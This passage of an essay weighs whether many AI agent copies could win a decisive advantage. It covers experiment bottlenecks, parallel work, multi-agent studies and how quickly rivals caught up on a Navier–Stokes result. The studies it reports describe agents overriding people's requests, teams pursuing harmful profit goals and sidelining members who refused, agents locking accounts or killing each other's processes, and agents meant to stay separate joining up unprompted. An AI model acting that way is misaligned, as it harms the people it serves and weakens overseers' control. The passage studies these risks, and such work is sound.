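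A team can also redesign the task so that fewer steps have to wait for earlier ones, as Carlini did with the compiler tests. Suppose a new material requires four decisions with ten options each, and every experiment takes a month. The team could test the ten options for each decision in turn, keeping the best each time, which would take 40 experiments over four months. Or it could test all 10,000 combinations at once and finish in one month. The faster plan needs 250 times as many, so extra copies of an agent help only if there are enough laboratories to run the experiments. More capable agents might avoid many of these experiments by predicting which combinations are worth testing, though how many probably varies widely between fields.

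A larger team can also take on more work, as Gustafson argued about larger computers. A thousand copies of a model may not finish one drug much sooner, but they could work on hundreds of drugs at the same time. Whether that gives a decisive advantage depends on what the advantage requires. A country that needs one particular weapon before its rival does cannot replace it with fifty other inventions, but a company with better products in fifty industries might become very powerful without being far ahead in any of them.

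The objection is weakest for work done entirely on computers. A team that searches software for security flaws needs no laboratory, can test its findings in minutes and can divide the code among any number of agents. The same agents could find and fix flaws in their owner's systems, so a large team would help with defence as well as attack.

Anthropic's experience suggests that having many agents doesn't automatically speed up a whole organisation. In the same system card, the company says that its internal measures do not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. The cause could be slow experiments and other serial work, but it could equally be the limits of the models themselves. More capable agents would remove only the second cause.

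### Whether many copies would act as one

The argument also depends on the copies pursuing a common goal, and copies with the same weights don't always do so. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks where several people shared something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other people's requests. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped when agents shared a budget. On group orders, software that made agents read their messages before ordering fixed more failures than rerunning the task did.

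In those tests the agents worked for different people, so some conflict was unavoidable. A single owner could give every copy the same instructions, but dividing the work can still change what a team does. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave single agents and teams twelve business tasks in which the most profitable solution was harmful. One task was to increase a bank's lending profits. In a similar real case, a bank had paid a settlement over discriminatory lending. With Claude Opus 4.1, now an old model, teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than single agents.

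Part of the gap arose because single agents refused the task more often. When some members of a team refused, the others stopped emailing them and finished the proposal without them. About 78% of the gap remained after Shen and colleagues removed all refusals. They attribute this remainder to agents concentrating on narrow subtasks and losing sight of limits on the whole job. A team can therefore pursue its main goal more effectively than one agent and still lose some of the other aims its members started with.

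More capable agents may also do more damage before they work out that they are in conflict. According to 冷眸, agents with conflicting goals in Anthropic's experiments sometimes locked accounts or ended each other's processes before they had identified the cause of the problem. By contrast, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that many agents OpenAI had meant to keep separate had joined a shared effort unprompted. These observations don't settle how superhuman copies would behave, but they count against assuming that a team's owner will decide when the copies cooperate.

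### How long a lead would last

Even a team that overcame all of these limits would need a lead that lasted long enough to use. The events around the Navier–Stokes proof show on a small scale how quickly others can respond. By August 22, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had used several companies' models to solve a version of the Euler problem. OpenAI heard a rumour about their work on September 1 and had its own, stronger result by September 5. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, although it can't rule out that data from Alpöge and Buckmaster's use of its products helped improve its models.

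OpenAI overtook two researchers in four days with a better model and far more agents, which could be cited as evidence for decisive advantages. The evidence against them is that the two researchers' lead lasted only about two weeks, and that a rumour was enough to start the effort that ended it. A mathematical proof is unusually easy to pursue in this way because it needs no factory and a computer can check it. A rival that had to build laboratories or power stations would take much longer to catch up, but the leading team would also have had to wait for its own to be built.
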